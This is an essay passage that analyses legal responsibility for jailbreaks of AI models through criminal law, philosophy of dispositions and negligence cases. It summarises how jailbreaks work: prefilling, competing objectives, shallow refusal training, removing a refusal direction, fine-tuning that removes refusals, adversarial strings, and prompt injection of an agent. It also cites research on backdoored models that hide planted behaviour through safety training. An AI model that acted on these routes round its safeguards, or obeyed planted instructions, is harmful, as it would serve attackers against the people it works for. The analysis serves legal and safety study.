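Some jailbreaks resemble deception or persuasion more than others. The rephrased request and the planted instruction are readable messages, so the description fits them fairly well. Krook also mentions prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. An automated search for a jailbreak might even find a string of characters that means nothing to a human reader. Such a string could not persuade anyone, and is more like a flashing light that triggers a seizure.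 That comparison does not obviously help the developer, though, because English courts treat epilepsy as an internal cause.

### Every output has two causes

A model can produce working attack code only if it has learned to write it and receives an input, so it may seem pointless to ask whether the model or the input was the cause.

*Roach* appears to resolve the difficulty in the developer's favour, because it left an outright acquittal open where outside factors had triggered an underlying condition. A model that refuses a plain request and complies only under attack meets that description, so nearly every jailbreak would be external. A test based on recurrence would instead make nearly every jailbreak internal, so neither approach helps distinguish between jailbreaks.

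The comparison with an ordinary reaction works better because it makes the question one of degree. An investigator can try the attacker's input on comparable models. If it also defeats most of them, the input explains most of what happened. If it defeats only this one, the explanation lies in how the developer trained and protected its model. The investigator can also try many mild rewordings on the same model to see how little it takes to jailbreak it. A developer that has kept the old version of its model can repeat a jailbreak thousands of times, whereas a court could not recreate the events that led to Rabey's act.

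The weak point is the choice of comparison models. If every developer has neglected the same flaw, the attack will work on all their models, and the cause will count as external under the test even though the developers were all careless.

### Kingston's case and the release of an existing inclination

*R v Kingston* (1994) is in some ways a better match than the automatism cases, because a jailbroken model loses its restraint but keeps its abilities. Barry Kingston, who is not the author cited above, was sexually attracted to boys. A man named Penn, who wanted to blackmail him, drugged a fifteen-year-old boy and arranged for Kingston to meet him. Kingston assaulted the boy, and Penn recorded it. Kingston argued in his defence that Penn had secretly drugged him too, and that he would otherwise have controlled himself.

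The trial judge told the jury that a drugged intention is still an intention, and they convicted Kingston. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because it thought the fault lay with the person who had drugged him, but the House of Lords restored it. Lord Mustill accepted that Kingston's loss of inhibition might justify a lighter sentence, but not an acquittal. He also feared that a new defence would be easy to fake and would draw juries into expert disputes about how a drug affects a particular personality.

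V could argue from this that the attacker merely released something that was already there. The argument fits the altered weights best, because the attacker changes the model's "brain" to remove a restraint, adds no knowledge of hacking, and gets code that the model could always have written. The argument would fit less well if the attacker had also trained the copy on new attack techniques.

Using *Kingston* against a developer has two problems. Kingston had an inclination, whereas most models are known only to have an ability, and many people who can pick locks have no wish to burgle anyone. Kingston was also guilty because of his own intention, but the developer didn't share the attacker's purpose and had trained the model to refuse. *Kingston* is a reason not to treat the missing restraint as the whole explanation for the harm, but it gives V no ground for making the developer pay.

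### Entrapment and predisposition

Courts also have to separate a person's own tendencies from outside pressure when the police induce a crime. In the United States, the federal defence of entrapment focuses on whether the accused was already disposed to commit the crime. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), a Nebraska farmer had bought magazines showing naked boys when that was legal. After the law changed, government agencies spent 26 months sending him letters and surveys from invented organisations, until he ordered illegal material. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction by five votes to four because the prosecution had failed to prove that he was disposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him.

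English law focuses on what the police did. Entrapment is not a defence there, but a judge can stop the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords said that a useful guide was whether the police had done no more than present the accused with "an unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime. Looseley had readily sold heroin to an undercover officer who telephoned and asked for it, and his conviction stood. In a case heard alongside his, officers had repeatedly supplied a man with cheap cigarettes while pressing him to find them heroin, and the Lords held that the trial judge had been entitled to stop the prosecution.

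The rephrased request is close to Looseley's telephone call, because the attacker does little more than an ordinary user might and the chatbot supplies the code almost at once. The searched-for attack is closer to *Jacobson*. A model that complies only after weeks of automated attempts has shown some resistance, just as Jacobson's long delay suggested that the government had created his willingness to buy. In both comparisons, the amount of pressure needed is evidence of how inclined the person or model already was to comply.

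The reasons for the entrapment rules do not apply to jailbreaking. Courts restrict entrapment because the state should not create crimes in order to punish them. They generally do not allow the defence when a private person persuaded the defendant to commit the crime, and jailbreakers are normally private persons. A court could therefore weigh the evidence as it does in entrapment cases, but it would have no reason to reach the same result.

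### Innocent agency

A person who uses someone blameless to carry out a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. Krook illustrates this doctrine of innocent agency with the case of Saunders and Archer, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The husband was the murderer, although his wife had given the child the apple.

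The doctrine fits AI easily because it does not require the intermediary to have a mind. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* explains that under the first of Hallevy's three models of AI crime, an AI system has no human attributes and is merely an innocent agent. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) also call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent in *Operational Agency*, and cite an American federal statute that punishes as the principal offender anyone who wilfully causes another to commit a crime.

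Of the four test cases, the planted instruction fits the automatism test best. The attacker puts an instruction in a web page, the agent carries it to the clinic's records, and the administrator who set the task knows nothing about it. Neither the software nor its user is culpable, so the doctrine holds the attacker responsible. In the other three cases, the attacker deals with the model directly, and a prosecutor could simply call the model a tool.

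Innocent agency identifies the principal criminal but doesn't settle who else was careless. If the wife's maid had seen Saunders poison the apple and said nothing, his guilt would not have excused her silence. Similarly, even if the attacker is fully criminally responsible, the deployer could still face a civil claim for letting the agent access patient records while it was reading a stranger's page.

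### Developer intent in two papers from 2026

Neither Krook nor Mukherjee and Chang use the automatism test, but both discuss jailbreaks and make the developer's position depend heavily on its safeguards.

Krook mainly examines criminal liability when AI agents plan crimes and hire people online to carry out parts of them. The paper assesses four kinds of party in each of five scenarios. Liability is clear in only one of the twenty combinations, where a user deliberately prompts an agent to commit a crime, by jailbreaking it if necessary. In ten others, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and Krook finds no liability in the remaining nine.

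The developer of the jailbroken agent is one of the parties whose liability is uncertain. Krook thinks the developer lacks criminal intent, since it can point to its safeguards as evidence that it wanted to prevent such crimes. It might still be criminally negligent if its own tests had revealed the danger and it had put no safety features in place. Krook adds that the common law is reluctant to punish failures to act. The main exception he discusses involves a passenger in a car who could have controlled the driver, and he says a developer is not in that position when a user prompts its model.

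That seems too generous to some developers. A company that hosts the model checks inputs and outputs and can cut off the user, so it is about as close to the passenger seat as a company can get. The remark is more convincing for a developer that has published its model's weights.

Krook also considers a developer that pleads an intervening act, a later act that may end an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. He would make the developer prove who the user was and that this user jailbroke the model, and possibly also that its safeguards were sufficient. He would limit the defence to sophisticated jailbreaks, because a developer should not benefit from having weak safeguards. The defence might therefore cover the searched-for attack but would not cover the rephrased request. The need for proof could decide the case. In Krook's scenario, the user is anonymous and the chat logs are missing, so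 nobody can show whether the agent departed from its instructions or the user jailbroke it.

Mukherjee and Chang propose using an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. They would infer intent from the goals the developer built into it, foresight from its capacity to predict outcomes, and the level of care from its safety design. A reward function designed to get round copyright protection would be evidence of a specific intent to infringe. An instruction to maximise user engagement whatever the consequences might show recklessness or negligence. By the same logic, extensive refusal training is evidence that a developer did not intend its model to help with hacking.

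Their demanding rule on foresight would treat a developer as knowing about risks flagged in its system's logs or described in its training data. If that data included public forum discussions of a jailbreak, the developer in the rephrased request could hardly claim ignorance. But a court might well hesitate to assume that the developer knew everything in so much text. A warning in a safety log is much better evidence, because the developer set up the log to learn about such risks.

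Mukherjee and Chang place primary liability on a sophisticated user who defeats robust safeguards with a malicious jailbreak. Such a user has in effect imposed "a new, harmful goal" on the system. They place primary liability on the developer when an innocent user's harmless prompt triggers a harmful output because the safeguards were brittle and known to fail.

The comparison changes both the quality of the safeguards and the innocence of the user, so neither of its situations covers the rephrased request, which combines a malicious user with brittle safeguards. Elsewhere they say that a manufacturer must design against reasonably foreseeable misuse and that courts can divide liability between several people at fault. Their approach therefore probably makes both the attacker and the developer liable, but they don't say in what proportions. The objection about persuasion also applies to the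 idea of a new goal. V could say that the model's only goal throughout was to follow instructions, and that the attacker simply gave it a bad instruction.

### What the test can sort

Courts developed the internal-external test to choose between an acquittal and an insanity verdict, not to decide who pays. Neither verdict awards the victim damages. The AI equivalent of a court's powers after an insanity verdict would be a power to make a developer retrain, restrict or withdraw a model that remains dangerous, even if nobody had been careless. Whether the harm is likely to recur is the right question for deciding when to use that power, although it does not help distinguish one jailbreak from another.

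In V's claim for damages, the useful part of the test is the comparison with other models. It can show whether the attack would have defeated any comparable system or exploited a weakness in one developer's model, which is evidence of whether better safeguards were possible. A judge would still have to decide how much protection the developer owed, whether the attacker's crime relieved the developer of responsibility, and how to divide the damages. The comparison also works only if technical evidence can establish what the model was disposed to do before the attack.

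## Does the harmful output come from the model or from the attack?

Fragility is a standard example of a disposition, since a glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers call the conditions that trigger a disposition the stimulus and the resulting behaviour the manifestation. V's case against the developer is that the model was disposed all along to write code for breaking into a clinic's records, and that the attacker supplied only the stimulus.

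### Masks, finks and mimics

On the simplest definition, a thing is disposed to behave in some way if it would behave that way whenever the stimulus occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample. A mask prevents the usual result without changing the object, like packing material that keeps a fragile glass from breaking when struck. A fink changes the object at the crucial moment, like a device that makes a dead wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. A mimic produces the usual result by an unusual route. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a person who hates the sound of styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish that somebody strikes, so the dish breaks when struck even though it isn't fragile.

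On one view, refusal training is like packing around a fragile glass, and a jailbreak is like a blow that gets through it. The model had the harmful tendency all along, as the glass was fragile all along. The developer might prefer to compare the attack to what philosophers call a fink, something that changes an object's tendencies when they are tested. The model would then have had no harmful tendency until the attacker came along. That comparison fails for a prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. It fits better when the attacker retrains the model, but only if the retraining gave the model a tendency it had lacked.

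A better reply for the developer is that its model was also disposed to refuse, and the attack masked that disposition. Turyn (2026) analyses manipulation this way in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*. In the main example, neuroscientists interfere with a man's brain just before he decides whether to kill someone. Turyn argues that the man keeps his ability to decide based on reasons, but the interference masks it and causes a decision that is only partly his own. Masks vary in strength, as thin and thick bubble wrap do, and a weak one reduces blame without removing it.

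Turyn adds that a mask does not excuse anyone who is responsible for it. A paramedic is not to blame for failing to save a patient if someone else handcuffed her to a streetlight, but she is to blame if she handcuffed herself there to avoid helping. The criminal courts' rule on prior fault works in much the same way.

A model can have a tendency to answer and a tendency to refuse at the same time, so V and the developer may both be right. A definition that allows for degrees is more useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manley and Wasserman hold that a thing has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the stimulus occurs. A steel bar that would break in a few very unusual cases is not fragile. Similarly, one input that produces harmful code proves little about a model. The share of possible ways of asking that would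 work matters more, though philosophers have found it very hard to say how to count or weight such cases.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a mask can be part of the object. Packing that keeps a glass from breaking is outside the glass, whereas refusal training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. On one view, if something inside an object prevents the behaviour, the object lacks the disposition. *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) argues that anyone who accepts masks at all should accept internal ones. A court doesn't have to settle this, because both sides would expect the same outputs from the same inputs. It would want to know whether training removed the harmful answer from the model or only blocked it, which is a technical question.

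### Two gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two faults in safety training, which it called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. This early explanation still shapes the research.

Objectives compete because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm. An attacker can word a request so that these aims conflict. For instance, if the model follows a harmless-looking instruction about how to phrase its answer, a refusal may become an unlikely continuation. Generalization is mismatched when pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training. The model can then understand requests in unusual formats in which developers never trained it to refuse.

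Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from the developers' own safety tests and 317 others that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked plainly. Attacks built on the two faults drew relevant answers to more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers' tests. When the researchers changed the wording that created a conflict, the effect disappeared, which suggests the conflict was what made the attacks succeed. They did not check whether the answers were accurate.

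Those models are long out of date, and how well current ones resist attack is a separate question, but the explanation is still relevant to the cause of the harmful output. Wei and colleagues point out that a jailbreak draws out an ability the model already has, whereas most earlier attacks on AI systems caused errors. They also think that making models larger won't solve the problem, because the conflict lies in what developers train them to do. Both points favour V, although even a developer that chooses its training objectives carefully can end up with a conflict between them.

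Extending the idea of competing objectives, Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that current training reinforces "shallow behavioral dispositions" to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that many of the most effective attacks set these norms against each other. Con artists do the same to people, but people can stop and think about which norm matters more. Millière argues that language models lack a robust ability to do this, including the newer models that reason step by step before answering. If that is right, these attacks work because the model lacks a capacity. But every developer's model would lack it, so we can't use its absence to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

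### The first few words of an answer

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one in the light of those before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. Some simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is

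P(whole answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(the rest | request and first token).

Suppose a model has a 0.5 probability of starting a harmful answer and a 0.9 probability of continuing once it has started, so the probability of the full harmful answer is 0.45. If training cuts the first probability to 0.0001 and leaves the second alone, the probability of the full answer falls to 0.00009. The model will look safe in almost every test, but once a harmful answer has started, the probability that it continues is still 0.9.

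Qi and colleagues tested base models, which have no safety training, on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with the opening words of an apologetic refusal. Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models could already continue a refusal convincingly, so safety training could succeed by teaching them little more than how to start one.

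Conversely, when the researchers gave the safety-trained Llama 2 the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and in 57.0% when given forty tokens. Trying different settings for the random choice of words, with the request unchanged, also produced harmful answers to more than half of the instructions. Nobody had crafted an input in that experiment, so it is hard to point to an external cause.

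The researchers trained the safe Llama 2 on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Six small updates to the weights raised the share of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six updates can hardly teach a model the contents of a hacking course, so most of the knowledge must have been in the model before its weights were altered.

### A switch for refusal

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can treat a pattern in these numbers as a direction in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. When the team removed this direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. When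 the team added it, the models refused harmless requests as well, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

The researchers restored the harmful answers without teaching the models anything, which is strong evidence that refusal training had masked the harmful ability in these models.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous, incomplete and impossible requests. Two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests of every kind, harmful or not. Cancelling the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models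 still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they had other reasons to decline.

According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), a single direction accounts for refusal in small models but not in those with eight billion weights or more. Arditi and colleagues had found a single direction in much larger models. The results may differ because the newer study used models that reason before they answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that such evidence may not hold beyond the model families that researchers have tested. Refusal looks more complicated in the later studies than it did in 2024, but none of them suggests that refusal training deletes a model's underlying ability to produce harmful output.

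### What survives a jailbreak

If the developer is right that an attack masks the model's disposition to refuse, some trace of that disposition should remain while the model produces the harmful answer. Several recent studies have found such a trace.

*Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues showing that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, also treats the two as apparently separable.

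*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a defence. Chat software puts a marker before each of the model's turns, and the researchers inserted the same marker in the middle of harmful answers. A simple classifier that read the model's activations at the marker could tell harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. The marker alone was often enough to make well-trained models stop and refuse. The classifier's success shows that the activations contained this information, but not that the model used it. The conversations were much harder to tell apart right after the user's request than later in the answer. A prompt may therefore succeed partly because it acts when the model has the least evidence of harm.

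Refusal can also weaken without an attacker. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines AI models that exchange activations instead of text. Training the link between them only on harmless tasks made the receiving model comply with more harmful requests, raising its compliance score to 31.1%. The score fell to zero when the researchers forced its answers to begin with a five-token refusal, so the model could still refuse but had become less likely to start a refusal on its own.

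These findings support the developer's description of the attack as a mask, but they don't excuse the developer. On Turyn's account, a mask excuses only those who neither created it nor carelessly allowed it. If the developer knew that a few words at the start of an answer could switch off its model's refusals, V could say that the developer left the handcuffs within the attacker's reach.

### Deeper safety training

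Developers can train a model to recover after a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and trained Llama 2 on them together with ordinary instructions. The rate at which the model continued a harmful opening fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. On the same 330 instructions, the success rate of attack strings found by automated search fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model was still vulnerable to retraining on harmful examples.

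*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a further gain from safety training in stages. The study measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th positions of an answer. Across three models, suppression averaged 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models also resisted harmful openings better.

However, this kind of protection fades in long answers. Zhang and colleagues considered Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, deeply trained, but found that it refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text in its own voice. A version of Gemma 2 with deeper training refused about half the time after 500 tokens, while the ordinary version almost never did. When the classifier read the model's activations at the inserted marker, refusals were close to 100%.

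Jailbreaks might also exploit a general trait, such as eagerness to please, in which case changing that trait would make the model refuse harmful requests more reliably. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tested this by training models to flatter and agree with users less. In a model with 35 billion weights, sycophancy fell by 62.0% compared with ordinary training, but refusals of harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. In a much smaller model, refusals became less frequent. An expert witness would need better evidence than this to blame a jailbreak on the model's eagerness to please.

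Testing a model from the outside can't fully show what training has removed. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a stable representation of a value, a shortcut or a deceptive strategy could all produce the same compliant answer. It cites 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which models kept deliberately planted harmful behaviour through several kinds of safety training. Training against attacks sometimes taught the models to hide the behaviour instead of removing it. The safest conclusion is that refusal training has masked the harmful ability in the open models whose internals researchers have examined, and that a developer who says its own training removed the ability should have to produce similar evidence.

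### Strings that nobody can read

When an attacker finds a jailbreak by search, the input that works may be a string that means nothing to a person. Research on image recognition gives a reason to doubt that the harmful output then comes only from the attack.

An adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these changes often alter real patterns in the data. In their terms, a feature is any measurement of a picture, and it is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label. It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker makes the worst small change to every picture. Many features are useful but not robust, and classifiers learn them because ordinary training rewards any pattern that helps predict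 the label.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to training pictures so that a standard classifier put each one in the wrong category. They then labelled each picture with that wrong category, so a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". To a person, all the labels looked wrong. The team trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures from ten categories. The new classifiers got 63.3% right when the team had picked the wrong categories at random, and 43.7% when it had always swapped a given category for the same other one. Normal training gives 95.3%, and guessing would give about 10%. The changes that people couldn't see must therefore have carried information that helps classify ordinary pictures. This would also explain why an attack on one classifier often works on another, because both have learned the same fragile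 patterns.

Others dispute the explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are real, useful features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suspect that adversarial examples arise because networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, which makes the concepts interfere with one another. They note that researchers have reached no consensus.

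In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) think there are two kinds of adversarial example. Some exploit patterns in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues said. Others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. They separate the two by checking whether an attack also works on classifiers trained in the same way from different random starting points. When the researchers cropped, flipped or slightly rotated the pictures, ordinary attacks still worked about 95% of the time, but about 86% of attacks designed not to transfer to other classifiers stopped working, and the classifier gave the right label again. Crawford and colleagues think there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds. In their tests, attacks that made only tiny changes to the pictures often relied on blind spots, while those that made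 larger changes mostly exploited patterns in the data.

It is uncertain how far this carries over from pictures to language, because jailbreaks are usually readable and draw out an ability instead of causing a mistake. But there is one direct link in a preliminary analysis by Arditi and colleagues, who found that meaningless strings added to a request interfere with the same refusal direction that they could cancel by hand. So a string that looks like noise to a person can act on the mechanism that the developer trained, and the cause isn't external just because nobody can read the string.

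### How much information can an attack supply?

Suppose that the attacker adds 20 tokens to a plain request, and that the model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible strings. Choosing one of them conveys at most

20 × log2(100,000) ≈ 332 bits,

or about 42 bytes. The code that comes back might be 1,000 tokens long. Program text is fairly predictable, but even at two bits per token it would contain 2,000 bits, six times as much as the string could have supplied. The plain request adds some information about what the attacker wants, and the random choice of words adds variety but no expertise. Most of the know-how in a long, detailed answer must therefore come from the model.

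The calculation gives a different result for the planted instruction. Hidden text can tell the agent which record to change and what to write there. The agent's database command may be shorter than that text, so nearly everything harmful in the command could have come from the attacker. The calculation is also of little use for altered weights, because retraining examples can easily contain more information than the answer the attacker eventually wants.

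Even where V can rely on the figures, they don't show how readily the model would have provided the code. V can use them only to answer a developer who says that the attacker wrote it. A short combination opens a safe and adds nothing to its contents, but nobody would conclude from this that the owner wanted the safe open. A model also supplies most of the content of every long answer, even a soup recipe, whether or not someone has jailbroken it.

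The length of the string also doesn't reliably show how much effort an attack takes. An attacker may need weeks to find one that works among 10^100 possible strings, but once it is public, anyone can paste it in within seconds.

### Signs of an internal or an external cause

The comparison with ordinary stress suggested trying the attacker's input on other models and rewording it. The table lists these two tests alongside two other signs, effort and readability.

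| Sign | What to measure | Suggests an internal cause | Suggests an external cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Attempts or hours needed to find the first input that works | A few casual attempts | A long, expert or automated search |
| Readability | Whether a person can understand the input | A plain request or a simple story | A meaningless string |
| Transfer | Share of comparable models that the same input defeats | Few or none | Most of them |
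| Ordinary rewording | Share of neutral rewrites that still work | Most of them | Almost none |

All four probably lead to the same conclusion about the rephrased request, which took little effort to find and was easy to read. Similar wordings would probably work, and the request would fail on models whose developers had blocked the technique.

The evidence about the planted instruction is mixed. The hidden text is readable, takes little effort to write and would probably work in many different wordings, which suggests that the cause is in the model. But it would also work on most other models, which suggests that the cause is in the attack. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about why attacks transfer, these findings don't conflict. An attack may defeat many models because they have all learned the same weakness, in which case the cause is inside each of them. Transfer is therefore better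 evidence of whether a weakness belongs to one developer or the whole industry than of whether the cause is in the model or the attack.

The signs can conflict in the opposite way for a string found by searching. If the string works on only one model, that suggests a fault in that model's weights, while the weeks of searching suggest an outside cause. Rewording the string can help settle this. If a trivial change stops it from working, it resembles the adversarial bugs of Crawford and colleagues. The flaw is in the developer's model, but it affects such a tiny share of possible inputs that it hardly counts as a disposition. If many variants work, the search has uncovered a broader tendency, and how long the search took matters less.

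Readability is the weakest of the four signs. A request in an unusual encoding may look like gibberish to a person yet easily exploit a wide gap in the safety training. A long fictional scenario may be easy to read even though an expert spent days refining it.

None of the signs works well for a model with altered weights, because it complies with almost anything. The investigator would have to test the original model instead and measure how much retraining it took to stop the refusals. Llama 2 needed only six updates, so by that measure its refusals were very easy to remove.

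Ordinary rewording deserves the most weight because it comes closest to measuring how often the model produces the harmful output. If 60 of 100 neutral rewrites produce the harmful code, the model has a strong tendency to supply it. If one in 10,000 does, the particular input explains most of what happened. But the result depends on who writes the rewrites. People who have seen the successful attack will stay close to it and get a high figure, while people who know only what the attacker wanted will get a lower one. V and the developer would each want to choose the writers, so an investigator should settle the method before anyone runs the test.

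## Are jailbreaks foreseeable, and does the attacker's crime let the developer off?

Foreseeability comes up twice in a negligence claim. A judge deciding whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care usually considers whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a danger to people in the claimant's position. If somebody else's act came between the defendant's carelessness and the injury, the court also asks whether that act was foreseeable. An unforeseeable crime can end a careless defendant's responsibility. American courts call an act that does this a superseding or supervening cause. The Tenth Circuit's *Randy Davenport* (2004), a federal appeal decided under Oklahoma law, explains both uses.

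In most US states the judge decides whether there was a duty, and can dismiss the claim before anyone has gathered evidence. The jury normally decides whether an intervening act was foreseeable. In 2009 Iowa's Supreme Court gave juries a larger role by telling judges to leave foreseeability out of the duty question. *The Impact of Delegating Foreseeability Analysis to the Finder of Fact* (2015) examines that change. The division between judge and jury could matter a great deal to V, because a developer would much rather persuade a judge at the outset that it owed V no duty than explain a jailbreak to a jury.

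### Third-party crime in the American Restatements

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of US common law called Restatements. Courts often follow them but don't have to.

Under Section 448 of the Second Restatement (1965), a third person's crime is a superseding cause even if the defendant's carelessness created the opportunity for it, unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that such an opportunity was likely to arise and that someone might take it. Under Section 449, if the likelihood of the third person's act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless, the act doesn't protect the defendant from liability, even if it was a crime.

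Section 449 is the rule most favorable to V. If reasonable care required the developer to guard against jailbreaks, the developer can't use a jailbreak as a defense. V would still have to prove that the developer took too little care.

The Third Restatement drops the word "superseding", but according to Open Casebook, an online collection of teaching materials, it reaches much the same results. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. Section 29, in the final wording quoted in *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010), limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Section 34 applies the same limit where an independent act or a force of nature also helped cause the harm.

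In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) illustrate section 34 with a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. In one version, a train driver who has plenty of time to stop hits the car out of malice. In another, a sinkhole swallows it. The manufacturer escapes liability in both cases because nobody would have predicted the event. The driver's malice matters only because it made the event unlikely. On this approach, an attacker's malice gives a developer no defence if the attack was the sort that developers expect.

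Goldberg and Zipursky think that the Third Restatement misdescribes the law. They argue that its rules, taken literally, would let someone hit by a driver with a violent temper sue the friend who co-signed the driver's car loan. Judges regularly reject such claims without a trial, and when they do hold people liable for enabling a wrong, they rely on narrower grounds than foreseeability. Even the Third Restatement's own comments on section 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), allow a judge to ask first whether an ordinary commercial activity should create a duty at all. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences.

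### The British approach

Under British law, people generally have no duty to stop others from doing harm. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers in charge of young offenders on an island went to bed, and some of the boys escaped, took a yacht and damaged another one. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe a duty to the owners of the damaged yacht, because its officers had control of the boys and an escape by boat was an obvious danger. Lord Reid said that a later human act breaks the chain of causation unless it was at least "very likely to happen".

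*Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal, had the opposite result. Littlewoods had bought a disused cinema and left it empty before demolition. Teenagers broke in and started a fire, which spread to neighbouring buildings. Neither the company nor the police had known about earlier attempts to start fires there, and the Lords rejected the neighbours' claims. Lord Mackay relied mainly on how improbable the fire would have seemed. Lord Goff reasoned instead that an owner generally has no duty to control trespassers. One exception he listed covers people who create a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off. In his example, someone stores fireworks for a village display in an unlocked shed, and everyone in the village knows this. Boys get in and play with the fireworks, and the neighbour's house burns down.

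V would probably rely on the fireworks comparison. The officers in *Dorset Yacht* are a poor comparison because a developer has no custody of its users, although it can refuse to serve them. V would also have to show that a chatbot able to write attack code is dangerous in the way a box of fireworks is, and not merely useful to criminals, as an empty building is to vandals.

### Fertiliser and bombs

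Two American cases about bombs are the developer's best precedents. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols used ammonium nitrate to destroy the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City. Victims sued ICI, which they said had made the ammonium nitrate and sold it as fertiliser through a farmers' cooperative in Kansas. They alleged that it was an explosive grade that absorbed fuel oil easily, and that known additives would have made it safer. They also alleged that two people from ICI or its group had helped run an industry symposium in the early 1970s at which a speaker warned that someone could drive a 20-ton lorry load into a town.

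The trial court dismissed the claim in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc* (1996). Under Oklahoma law a later act is a supervening cause if it meets three conditions:

- It was independent of the defendant's original act.
- It was adequate by itself to bring about the harm.
- It was not reasonably foreseeable.

The judge found the bombing independent because selling fertiliser doesn't invite a bombing or ordinarily lead to one. He found it adequate because the bombers caused the injuries directly, even though the fertiliser had helped them. He accepted that ICI could have foreseen that criminals might make a bomb from ammonium nitrate somewhere in the United States. But he held that this was too general to make the bombing foreseeable, since the typical buyer of fertiliser from a rural cooperative is a farmer. The federal appeal court upheld the dismissal in 1998.

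The following year another federal appeal court decided *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), which arose from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing that killed six people. The Port Authority, which owned the buildings, pointed to a process patented in 1968 that made ammonium nitrate fertiliser non-detonable at little extra cost. Anyone could use the process for free after 1985, and several European countries had restricted explosive fertilisers. The court still held that the manufacturers had no duty to prevent the bombing and had not legally caused it. The fertiliser wasn't explosive until the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals, the manufacturers had no control over it after the sale, and the bombing had nothing to do with its intended purpose. The judges thought that one accidental explosion fifty years earlier, one American bombing almost thirty years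 earlier and scattered attacks abroad showed only a remote possibility of such an attack.

### Airport screening and cockpit doors

Judge Alvin Hellerstein reached a different result in *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003). People injured on the ground and relatives of those killed there had sued the airlines and their security companies for letting the hijackers on board. The airlines accepted that they owed a duty to their passengers but denied owing one to people in the buildings. They argued that the terrorists' intentional acts made the case different from an ordinary crash, and that the number of possible claimants was almost limitless.

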